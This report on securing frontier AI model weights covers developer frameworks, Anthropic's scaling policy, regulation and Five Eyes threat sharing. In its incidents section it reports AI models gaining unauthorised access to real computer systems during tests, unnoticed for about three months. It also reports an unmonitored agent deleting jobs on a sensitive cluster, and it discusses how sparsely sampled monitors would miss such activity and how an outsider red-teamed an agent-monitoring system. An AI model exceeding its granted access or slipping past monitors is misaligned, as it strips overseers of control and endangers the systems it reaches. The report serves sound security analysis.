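Finally, an assessor can look at how the developer discovered past incidents, how long that took, what it changed afterwards and whether an outsider confirmed the change. This evidence is hard to fake, but it is available only after an incident, and it makes companies that disclose more look worse. A developer with no published incidents may be secure, or may not have noticed any.

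### What the five developers say

Nearly all the large developers promise something about protecting weights, but the promises differ a good deal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, found weight security in 11 companies' policies. The table uses Anthropic's 2026 documents and the other four companies' 2025 frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so the date is the first thing to check.

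| Developer | Attacker it claims to stop | Exclusions or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, and states with new chains of attack |
| OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*) | Lists kinds of control, including independent audits, without a grade of attacker | A reader can't tell which attackers are out of scope |
| Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*) | Recommends RAND levels by capability, from SL2 up to SL4 for fully automated AI research | Recommending a level is different from claiming to have reached it |
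| Meta (*Frontier AI Framework*) | Promises protection against hacking and theft for high-risk models | Only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practical |
| xAI (*Risk Management Framework*) | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | States |

None of the five frameworks claims to stop a top-priority state operation. Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest to check in principle, because it uses a scale that outsiders also use. Meta is the hardest to hold to its wording, because it decides for itself what is commercially practical. A published intrusion test simulating a specified grade of attacker would be better evidence of security than any of these statements, but none of the frameworks contains one.

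### Anthropic's claim in detail

Anthropic has published the most, so its claim is the best one to examine. It calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Unlike RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders, ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders.

Until May 2025 that exclusion was narrower, explicitly covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that the biological weapons risk it had in mind requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a fair argument about amateurs who want a weapon, but it doesn't address the threat from a foreign intelligence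 service, which needs to recruit only one of those few employees.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, instead separates what Anthropic plans to do as a company from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Those recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For itself, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to pursue several research projects on stronger security.

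Even Anthropic's recommendation for automated AI research has a gap. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by top-tier states, will become much more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. But SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a model that can automate AI research would probably attract one.

Anthropic's schedule is also tight. In its roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, it says its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time it has a model this capable, but on those dates the model could easily come first. It also says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness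 against future attackers.

Some of the work in the roadmap is more ambitious than the policy requires. Anthropic has built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security to see how much the security slows people down, though it put little effort into comparable physical protection. It plans to run some inference in isolated environments soon, although in May it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights, which would help against tampering.

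GovAI, a research organisation, broadly defends Anthropic's new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one.

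His complaint is especially strong for security, because so little of the evidence is public. Whether it is a decisive objection depends on who else gets to judge the argument.

### Who has checked Anthropic

The policy provides for several kinds of check, but none guarantees a test of weight security. Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers see nearly everything, publish their conclusions and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those are good terms, but the duty to commission a review depends on Anthropic's own finding that a model has crossed the threshold.

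About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review deliberately does not assess results, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time even if the outbound limits described in the report were set far too high.

METR has done some of the outside checking so far. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR was satisfied with how Anthropic presented the evidence in its February report but thought the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. The review covered what the models can do, so it isn't evidence of how well Anthropic protects them.

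A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to ai.rud.is. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This is the kind of evidence to look for, because a named outsider attacked a working defence and found weaknesses. However, the test covers one person's work on one system and dates from early 2026.

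"Red-teaming" can mean several things, so a buyer should ask what the team attacked. In October Anthropic announced that it had reached its goal of world-class internal red-teaming ahead of schedule. Its automated system attacked the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, and matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The result is not evidence of how hard it would be to break into a cluster.

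Most public information about intrusion tests describes plans rather than results. In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans to hire a range of outside testers and simulate insider threats and compromised software (Anthropic, 2026). It also planned to plant fake model weights as bait to expose anyone who accessed them. A buyer under a confidentiality agreement could reasonably ask for the results of any tests.

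Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually get. This will help with security only if the evaluators are allowed to examine the controls protecting model weights, including the six with redacted caveats, and not just the models.

### What the incidents add

The incidents of summer 2026 tested how quickly developers notice a problem, which policies rarely describe well. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and an outside company's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed.

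According to a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar, which draws on Anthropic's own answers, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

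That may be a little strong, but Anthropic's sampling rates support it. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents occurred in a category of traffic where monitors checked 0.2% of records. If an attack left 100 records and each had an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor would check at least one of them only 18% of the time, and would still have to detect the attack.

The same risk report describes other failures that follow this pattern. An unmonitored AI agent deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological misuse were off for traffic from contractors who rate the model's answers. The setting that turned them off also disabled the record of what they would have flagged.

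Contractors at outside firms used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including an unreleased one that was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and no weights were involved. A company's stated response time often covers only the period after it learns of an intrusion, so a buyer should ask how long passed between the first intrusion and the first alert.

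Slow detection weakens a cap on outbound data more than anything else. If a theft of weights also went unnoticed for 90 days, a thief sending 100 kilobytes a second could take 778 gigabytes, over five times the size of a trillion-weight model at the best-tested level of compression. Anthropic may well watch its weights more closely than it watched those tests, but outsiders can rely only on its own statements about this.

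Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's internal security was not a contributing factor, because the models didn't have to break out of anything. This is true of the break-in itself, but Anthropic also concedes that it relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. A developer that rents data centres similarly depends on other companies' configurations.

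The same post lists changes, most of them begun in April, before anyone knew about the incidents. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Internal services now have to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. After the incidents, Anthropic added a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

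These measures are specific, and blocking traffic by default is a particularly good one, but the only evidence for most of them is still Anthropic's own account. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, by the end of August Anthropic was planning an independent review of its incidents with METR, while OpenAI had already published METR's review of OpenAI's incident. OpenAI's incident was more serious, but the company had given outsiders better evidence on this point.

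### Estimates of actual levels

Outsiders have tried to estimate developers' security levels with little information. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought some very advanced ones might have begun on SL4 measures, while others were at a much lower level. Hers is an informed guess, because she leads work on SL5 and talks to these companies, but she pointed out that none of this is public. The later Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just under level 3 is broadly consistent with her estimate.

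Neither estimate comes with a published method, and a single number doesn't show where a developer's security is uneven. A company could have SL4 controls on its outbound traffic but SL2 controls on its contractors, and a thief would target the contractors. Anthropic's own exclusions are better evidence than either estimate. It puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, so it isn't claiming to meet all of RAND's SL3, though it may do so in practice.

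Anthropic also expects security to get harder. It adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and its models attract more skilled attackers as the models improve. Closing off distillation also gives those who want the models' capabilities more reason to steal the models. A security estimate from early 2025 could therefore be too high today even if no company has removed any controls.

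### Four ways to make security count

Voluntary disclosure leaves the developer to choose the attacker, the exclusions and the reviewer. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, looked at seven American systems for enforcing security, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care. They found that a working system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps. They then set out four options for AI and rated them:

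| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, since nobody has tried any of these systems on frontier developers.

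Under government-enforced standards, Congress would pass a law and a new institute in the Department of Commerce would apply it to every developer of high-risk models. Its main strength is that it is the only one of the four options designed to defend against states. It is also the only one of the three compliance systems in which the government would run its own intrusion tests, alongside inspections and protection for whistleblowers. The institute could suspend a company's operations. The main weakness is the cost to companies. Any detailed rules the regulator writes may also be out of date by the time they apply.

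Authorisation for federal use would extend the system that the US government already uses to approve cloud services. A developer that wanted government business would submit a security plan, pass an outside assessment and renew its approval. This needs no new law, and the government can refuse to buy from a company much more quickly than it can prosecute one. But a developer can avoid the rules by giving up the contracts, and Company B would have no reason to apply if it kept its research model for internal use. The requirements would also depend on how sensitive the government's use is, which may have little to do with how badly a foreign state wants the weights.

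In an industry-led system, a consortium would write the standard, outside auditors would check it and a public register would list the companies that passed. Companies would probably take rules more seriously if they had helped to write them, and their engineers know which measures work on a real cluster. The weakness is that the consortium needs members. If a strict standard drives away two of the five largest developers, there will be pressure to relax it until they come back. (Whether allied governments could recognise a shared certificate is a separate matter.)

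Self-regulation with government help would impose no requirements on developers. The government would share intelligence, help write standards, and let developers use some of its own intrusion testing and staff vetting. The strongest argument for this option is that it offers things a company can't buy, above all a check of job applicants against intelligence files. It could also start sooner than the other options. But it would help only companies that ask, and the least careful developers are the least likely to do so.

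Mitch and colleagues think the choice among the four options should depend on how much harm frontier AI could do and whether market incentives are enough. For Company A, industry certification with published audit findings would probably be enough. For Company B, only the first option makes much sense, because the public would bear most of the damage from a theft and the attacker would be a state. The fourth option is worth having in either case, since government testers and vetting would make any of the other three work better.

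Anthropic's June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* also proposes a legal regime in which frontier developers would answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results of their safety tests (Anthropic, 2026). The proposal is partly in Anthropic's own interest, because it would bind competitors to things Anthropic already does, but it would also take away Anthropic's excuse that it can't act alone.

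### The law by late 2026

So far governments have chosen lighter rules than RAND's first option.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Does it reach security against states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce it from August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | Possibly, depending on what "adequate" means |
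| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework that the developer must follow | Only if the developer promises it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | Only if the developer promises it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audits of developers | Only if the audited standard does |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No binding duty of any kind |

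The EU's duty is the strongest on paper. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It also covers the physical infrastructure, so a developer is responsible for security even at a data centre it rents. Developers who follow the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act must name the attackers they defend against, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they should expect. Company B would find it hard to argue that it shouldn't expect attacks from a state.

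In August 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers began and it sent out requests for information. The Commission can use these requests to get answers that a customer can't, and a company that gives false answers risks a fine. But the requests only produce documents, and the Commission would still need engineers to test the claims in them.

California's law requires the largest frontier developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders, and then to do what they said. A false claim can bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer sets its own standard, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise less.

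California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for research, the developer might not have to report the theft under this requirement.

New York's law follows the same approach but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Illinois also requires audits, which the other two states do not, but only from 2028. That is late if Anthropic is right about early 2027. How demanding an audit is also depends on the standard auditors apply. If they check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, a company whose framework excludes attacks by foreign states can pass every year without defending against them.

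The White House Accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, which reported the signing in September 2026, it includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could produce useful audits sooner than Illinois will if the companies let the auditors examine weight security and publish what they find, but nobody can force the companies to allow this.

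Complying with these rules is therefore weak evidence that a developer is secure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written in late 2025, is an example of the framework a developer might publish, based mainly on the EU code and partly on California's law. METR warned that it did not believe the example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

A large customer can ask for more than the law requires. A bank or a government department could require the developer by contract to name the grade of attacker it defends against, pay for a yearly intrusion test by a team of at least that grade, and report any unauthorised access to the weights within days, even if no one was hurt. A test at OC3's full budget would cost about $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training the model.

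## What the Five Eyes agencies share and how it reaches a data centre

An intrusion test shows how well a developer's defences work, but not whether a foreign intelligence service is already trying to get past them. The Five Eyes agencies sometimes know about such an attempt before the developer does, because they spy on the attackers. They share much of what they learn with each other, but passing it to a company takes longer because they have to hide how they found out.

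### One warning, from intercept to search

Agencies rarely describe how they handled a particular warning, so this example is invented, though its steps follow well-known rules. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) intercepts a conversation between two officers of a foreign intelligence service. One says he can log in to the management systems of an American data centre with a contractor's password. A cloud provider runs the site, and Company B trains its research model there.

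ASD first has to work out which site the officers are discussing, because they may use a nickname for their target or mention only an internet address. This could take an afternoon or several weeks, and even then ASD may not know that Company B rents the site.

ASD then sends a report to its American counterpart, the NSA. This is probably the fastest step, because the two agencies have exchanged intelligence for decades. But the report comes under originator control, the rule that an agency may pass on shared intelligence only with the consent of the agency that supplied it. NSA analysts can use the report in their own work, but they have to ask ASD before giving it to CISA, the FBI or Company B, unless ASD has already approved those readers. If the NSA adds British intelligence about the same hackers, GCHQ has to agree as well.

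Originator control lets ASD protect its source. If the foreign service realises that someone overheard this conversation, it will change how its officers communicate, and ASD will lose the source of all its future warnings too. Without a say over who sees its reports, ASD would probably share fewer of them. The rule slows down individual warnings, but it also helps explain why the partners share so much.

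To get consent more easily, the agencies write a sanitised version, which leaves out anything that could reveal the source. In the United States this is often called a tearline, after the line on a page below which a reader could tear off the less secret part. The same intelligence might end up in three versions:

| Version | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Approved analysts at ASD and the NSA | The conversation, the officers' names, the contractor's account, the site |
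| Private warning | The cloud provider and Company B | The contractor's name, two internet addresses, "since early March" |
| Public advisory | Anyone | State hackers are using contractors' accounts to get into data centre management systems |

The private warning contains nearly everything a security team needs. The team has to know what to look for, where, and how far back to search, but not how ASD found out. Some useful details, however, also identify the source. If dozens of people could have noticed the two internet addresses, ASD can release them safely. If only the two officers knew which contractor they had compromised, naming the contractor would tell them that somebody was listening, so ASD may agree to release only something closer to the public version.

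That loss of detail matters a lot when an intruder uses a real employee's password. A search for unusual behaviour might catch 80% of the intruder's logins but also flag 0.5% of the honest ones. If the provider's management systems had a million logins in the past year, 50 of them the intruder's, the security team would get about 5,000 false alarms and 40 real ones. If the warning names the contractor, and its staff account for only 10,000 of the logins, searching only those logins would produce about 50 false alarms and the same 40 real ones, few enough for the team to check in a day.

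In the United States, CISA or the FBI would then normally deliver the warning, and in the other four countries the public-facing cyber security agency would. These agencies often contact organisations. Australia's ASD, for example, issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. That is about 12 a day, so most of them are probably brief.

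When a data centre is rented, it isn't obvious whom an agency should call. The stolen password belongs to a contractor, the cloud provider runs the management systems, and Company B owns the weights. An agency that knows only the internet address will probably call the provider, which may not tell Company B for days. Company B's contract should require the provider to pass on warnings within hours, and Company B should give the agencies a phone number that somebody answers at night.

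The company may also be unable to act freely on what an agency tells it. Cancelling the contractor's password at once would be the safest way to protect the weights, but it might alert the intruder. The agency may therefore ask the company to watch the intruder for a while to learn what else he has reached. This can be reasonable on an office network, but it is much riskier when the intruder is close to the weights. In that case, the company should agree only if it can cut him off within seconds.

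Together, these delays could make a warning arrive too late. At a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief could copy a trillion-weight model, at the best-tested level of compression, in about 17 days, so a warning that took three weeks to get through the agencies would arrive after the theft. A cap of 10 kilobytes a second would extend the copying time to about 170 days, giving the agencies more time to help.

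### Who at a company may see the secret version

Sometimes the sanitised version is too vague to use, and an agency would rather show the company the classified one. The reader must then have a security clearance, a need to know and, usually, an approved room to read it in. In the United States, government contractors can have staff cleared for their contracts, and agencies also sponsor clearances for some people at companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies can sometimes clear a person for a single briefing, which is quicker but helps only if they already know whom to invite.

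This suits a defence manufacturer better than an AI developer, many of whose engineers aren't US citizens and so usually can't get a clearance. The only person at Company B with the right clearance may be a lawyer or an executive who can't search the logs and may not be allowed to tell an engineer the reason for a search. If the agency approves, that person can still tell the engineer to check a contractor's logins since March, but without knowing the reason, she can't use her knowledge of the network to suggest a better search.

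Company B should therefore try to get security clearances for at least two people, one who knows the network well and one who has the authority to stop the cluster. It also needs to decide in advance which instructions its engineers will follow without an explanation. Otherwise it could lose a day arguing over whether to stop 100,000 accelerators when almost nobody in the building is allowed to know the reason.

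A clearance from one country doesn't automatically entitle its holder to another's secrets. If Company B's head of security is British and has a British clearance, the NSA might have to send the material through GCHQ. A developer with sites in several countries needs a contact at the local agency in each country. Britain made this somewhat easier in 2024 by designating data centres as critical national infrastructure, which gives their operators a closer relationship with the government.

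### What happened with Volt Typhoon

The joint warnings about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American agencies attribute to the Chinese state, show how this works in practice. CISA (2023) announced the first on 24 May 2023 in *U.S. and International Partners Release Advisory Warning of PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity*. According to the announcement, seven agencies published the warning: CISA, the NSA and the FBI from the United States, and the public-facing cyber security agencies of the other four countries.

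The agencies described a technique called living off the land, in which the intruders use the administration tools already on the victim's machines and mostly avoid installing malicious software. This makes their activity look much like that of the victim's own staff. The advisory gave defenders technical signs of an intrusion to search for and ways to make one harder.

NSA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023) credits private companies with finding that the activity affected networks across American critical infrastructure, so the warning didn't depend only on secret intelligence. The companies' involvement probably made it easier to publish the technical details, because the attackers couldn't tell which came from a company's logs and which, if any, came from an intercept.

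The second advisory followed 259 days later, on 7 February 2024, together with a guide to detecting the technique (CISA, 2024). Three more American bodies, responsible for energy, the environment and transport security, had joined, bringing the total to ten. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the American agencies confirmed that the group had got into several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years, so it had got in by early 2019, more than four years before the first public warning.

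The American agencies also thought the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, and concluded with high confidence that spying wasn't its main purpose. Canada added that the direct threat to its own infrastructure was probably lower, but that disruption in the United States would likely spread across the border. Australia and New Zealand thought their own infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity. A joint advisory therefore doesn't mean that all five countries face the same threat, and a company with sites in several of them should read each country's assessment.

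Several details of the warning apply directly to data centres, though they weren't its main subject. The agencies warned that the group's access could allow it to manipulate the heating and cooling of server rooms. In some cases it could also have reached surveillance cameras. In one confirmed case the intruders had moved from the office network to a control system and could have reached a second. Some victims were small organisations that provided essential services to larger ones, as a firm that maintains a data centre's chillers does. The group also studied its victims closely, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, which would defeat monitoring that looks for logins at night.

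On 19 March 2024 the agencies released a shorter fact sheet for the leaders of infrastructure organisations. CISA (2024) describes it as guidance on which protective steps to take first. This was a sensible addition, because the people who read technical advisories often can't approve the money to act on them.

It is hard to tell how much the first advisory helped. In February 2024 the American agencies, drawing on their own work at compromised organisations, said they had established since May 2023 that the activity was part of a broader campaign. Some of those victims may have searched their systems because of the first warning and then called for help, but the agencies may equally have found them independently. The second advisory links to a Justice Department announcement that the government had disrupted a network of hijacked routers the hackers used to hide their activity. This is better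 evidence of a direct effect on the attackers, but that effect came from government action, not from companies following advice.

The case shows the limits of a public warning. The intruders used valid accounts and deleted some records of their activity, so a company without good logs might find nothing even if it followed the advice exactly. One of the four actions at the top of the February advisory is to turn on logging and store the logs centrally. That helps with future intrusions, but it can't recover records of the last five years. Attackers can also read a public advisory and learn what defenders are now looking for.

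Even so, the agencies were right to publish. They couldn't have called every small water company in five countries, and they may not have known who many of the victims were. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an agency could call all of them in a morning. When a threat is to frontier models, agencies should usually give the developers a detailed private warning first, then publish one later for contractors and smaller firms.

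### Joint guidance on AI

The Five Eyes agencies also publish advice on securing AI systems. The first major document, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, came out in November 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA led the work, and agencies from many countries outside the Five Eyes also signed it. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of an AI system. The advice is sound, but it is broad because it has to suit a small company building a chatbot as well as a frontier developer.

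The second document, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), is the most useful for protecting weights. In it, the American agencies and their four allies called model weights a particularly critical component to protect. They advised organisations to isolate weight storage aggressively, for instance in a separate enclave or a hardware security module, a sealed device of the kind banks use to guard their cryptographic keys. They also recommended turning off communication hardware that a system doesn't need and protecting against stray signals.

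The agencies' guidance is close to the approach in the draft SL5 standard, and it appeared several weeks before RAND's main study of weight security. But its recommendations are brief and give few details on how to carry them out for a very large model. An ordinary hardware security module, for example, can hold the key to a frontier model but not the model itself. The agencies recommended hardware protection only "as feasible", which gives companies wide discretion to decide that it isn't feasible.

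According to NSA (2024), the guidance was intended for owners of national security systems and for defence companies that run AI systems developed by others. Frontier developers and their cloud providers most need to know how to protect a frontier model's weights, but neither group fits that description neatly.

In May 2025 American and allied agencies published guidance on the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. It covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data, and gradual changes in real-world data that make a model less accurate. The agencies recommended tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes, which are good measures for developers too.

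A year later, agencies from all five countries co-wrote guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies considered the risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as attacks on it, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that they advised organisations to start with lower-risk tasks. Frontier developers have particular reason to follow this advice, since they let agents run jobs on the clusters that hold their most valuable models. But an organisation adopting an agent usually buys a finished product, whereas a developer may be testing a model whose abilities nobody knows yet.

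On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned business leaders in a joint statement that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. They asked leaders to reduce the number of systems exposed to the internet, install updates faster, replace unsupported equipment, restrict who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They also encouraged organisations to use AI for defence. They acknowledged that none of these actions was new. They described AI as making every organisation easier to attack, but didn't discuss it as a target for theft or mention model weights or data centres.

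Ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists AI and national security as one of five priorities, alongside state threats, terrorism, organised crime and security at major events. The Australian Department of Home Affairs records that the ministers discussed which characteristics of an AI model might require additional government scrutiny, but they didn't agree on a definition, a threshold or a list of models. They also shared lessons from national exercises that simulated AI emergencies. These could be valuable if the scenarios included a theft of weights, but the communiqué doesn't describe them. The ministers' firmest commitment on AI was to timely access to frontier models, which is a different aim from keeping others out, and every new access route needs protection.

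The agencies have continued to write mainly for organisations that use AI. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that in October 2026 the five countries' cyber security agencies published advice on managing the use of tokens, the units AI companies usually charge by. They warned that an attacker could use up an organisation's allowance or run up its bill, and suggested reserving capacity for cyber defence. They also said that a sudden rise in token use can be a sign that somebody is taking data out. A developer could use the same signal to look for distillation, but that wasn't the purpose of the advice.

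Very little of this public record is about frontier data centres. The April 2024 guidance contains a few pages of directly relevant advice, the data and agent guidance apply in part, and the statements by agency heads and ministers hardly apply. The general advice is still useful because most companies around a frontier developer, such as its contractors, landlords and smaller suppliers, are ordinary organisations with ordinary weaknesses, and an attacker may well start with them. The breaches at Fireworks AI began with the kinds of problem this advice addresses. But Company B, which is preparing to defend against a state's top-priority operation, should already have done everything the agency heads asked for.

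The agencies may tell developers much more in private. Public guidance can't show how often an agency has called a frontier developer about a specific threat, and the agencies have good reasons not to say. There is some sign that governments want to use the Five Eyes to share this kind of information. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security and promised to share more information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). That promise covers sharing between the two governments, so somebody would still need to pass the information on to companies.

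### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023. MeriTalk reports that the April 2024 guidance was the centre's first publication. The centre promotes the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. According to a summary that NASNI Consultants reposted in 2024, it is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. Its aims included finding and countering weaknesses in AI systems and working with industry, universities, national laboratories and some foreign partners.

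In theory, this centre is the best place to turn Five Eyes intelligence into something a developer can use. Its staff work for the agency that receives the secret reports, and they can learn enough about AI clusters to tell which details matter. An analyst who doesn't know what a checkpoint is might delete the one fact in a warning that a developer needs. But these descriptions of the centre are from 2024, and its focus on the defence industry could exclude developers with no defence contracts. The centre also can't release an ally's intelligence without the ally's consent.

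The NSA now has another reason to talk to frontier developers. In an executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), President Trump told several agencies to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

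The order mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its detailed instructions cover defending government networks, finding software flaws, testing models and prosecuting criminals. It requires confidentiality and protection against insiders when the government gets access to a model, but sets no standard for the data centre where the developer keeps the weights. Regular contact over testing might still help indirectly, because a developer that already has staff with security clearances and a direct line to the NSA would be much easier to warn.

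### Sharing between companies

AI companies can also get threat information without relying on secret intelligence, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data. The second is threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who the attackers might be and what signs they leave. The third is dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

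The second category matters most to a data centre. If one developer finds a malicious software package on its cluster, it can send the package's fingerprint to other developers the same day, and they can search for it without needing a security clearance. The companies also understand each other's systems far better than most government analysts do. An attacker who has built tools for one AI cluster will probably try them on another, so one shared discovery could stop several attacks.

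However, members can share only what they have noticed, and a skilled state may go unnoticed for years. The members are also competitors, and a company that reports a break-in early reveals a weakness to its rivals, and perhaps to its customers if the news gets out. Its lawyers may therefore want to wait until the investigation is over, and by then the attacker may have moved on to the next company. The agreement would be more useful if it set a deadline, for example by requiring members to share the technical signs of an attack within 24 hours, without the victim's name.

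The two routes could work well together. An agency could check an attack pattern reported by one developer against secret intelligence, then tell all the developers that the pattern was worth searching for, without explaining why. Because the pattern came from a company, releasing it would reveal little about the agency's own sources. The forum says its mandate covers sharing with government and civil society as well as within the industry, but the 2025 agreement is between its members.

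### Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse

The June executive order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise reports. AI models now find flaws so quickly that several organisations may be examining the same one while nobody looks at another. Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent this duplication, confirm which flaws are real, and get repairs to the companies that need them. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said that engineers from government and industry will work together to sort and fix the flaws. The White House declined to name the companies taking part.

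An AI data centre could benefit a good deal from this, because a single flaw can expose thousands of its nearly identical servers. Hearing about such a flaw a week before attackers find it would help the operator more than most general advice. But Gold Eagle covers only flaws, so the operator might learn from it that a controller needs an update, but not that a foreign intelligence service has stolen a contractor's password.

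SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as mainly a way to coordinate, since it doesn't order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the government hadn't said which agency would run the initiative from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Two weeks later, the government still hadn't published rules on how companies could join or what confidentiality they could expect, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

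Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War jointly manage Gold Eagle, and that it has passed on its findings through VINCE, a platform CISA already used to coordinate repairs with software makers. CISA replaced VINCE with a more automated platform on 17 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). Building on an existing system seems wise, because software makers already know how to use it. Companies deciding whether to take part still have to consider their legal liability and who will see what they submit.

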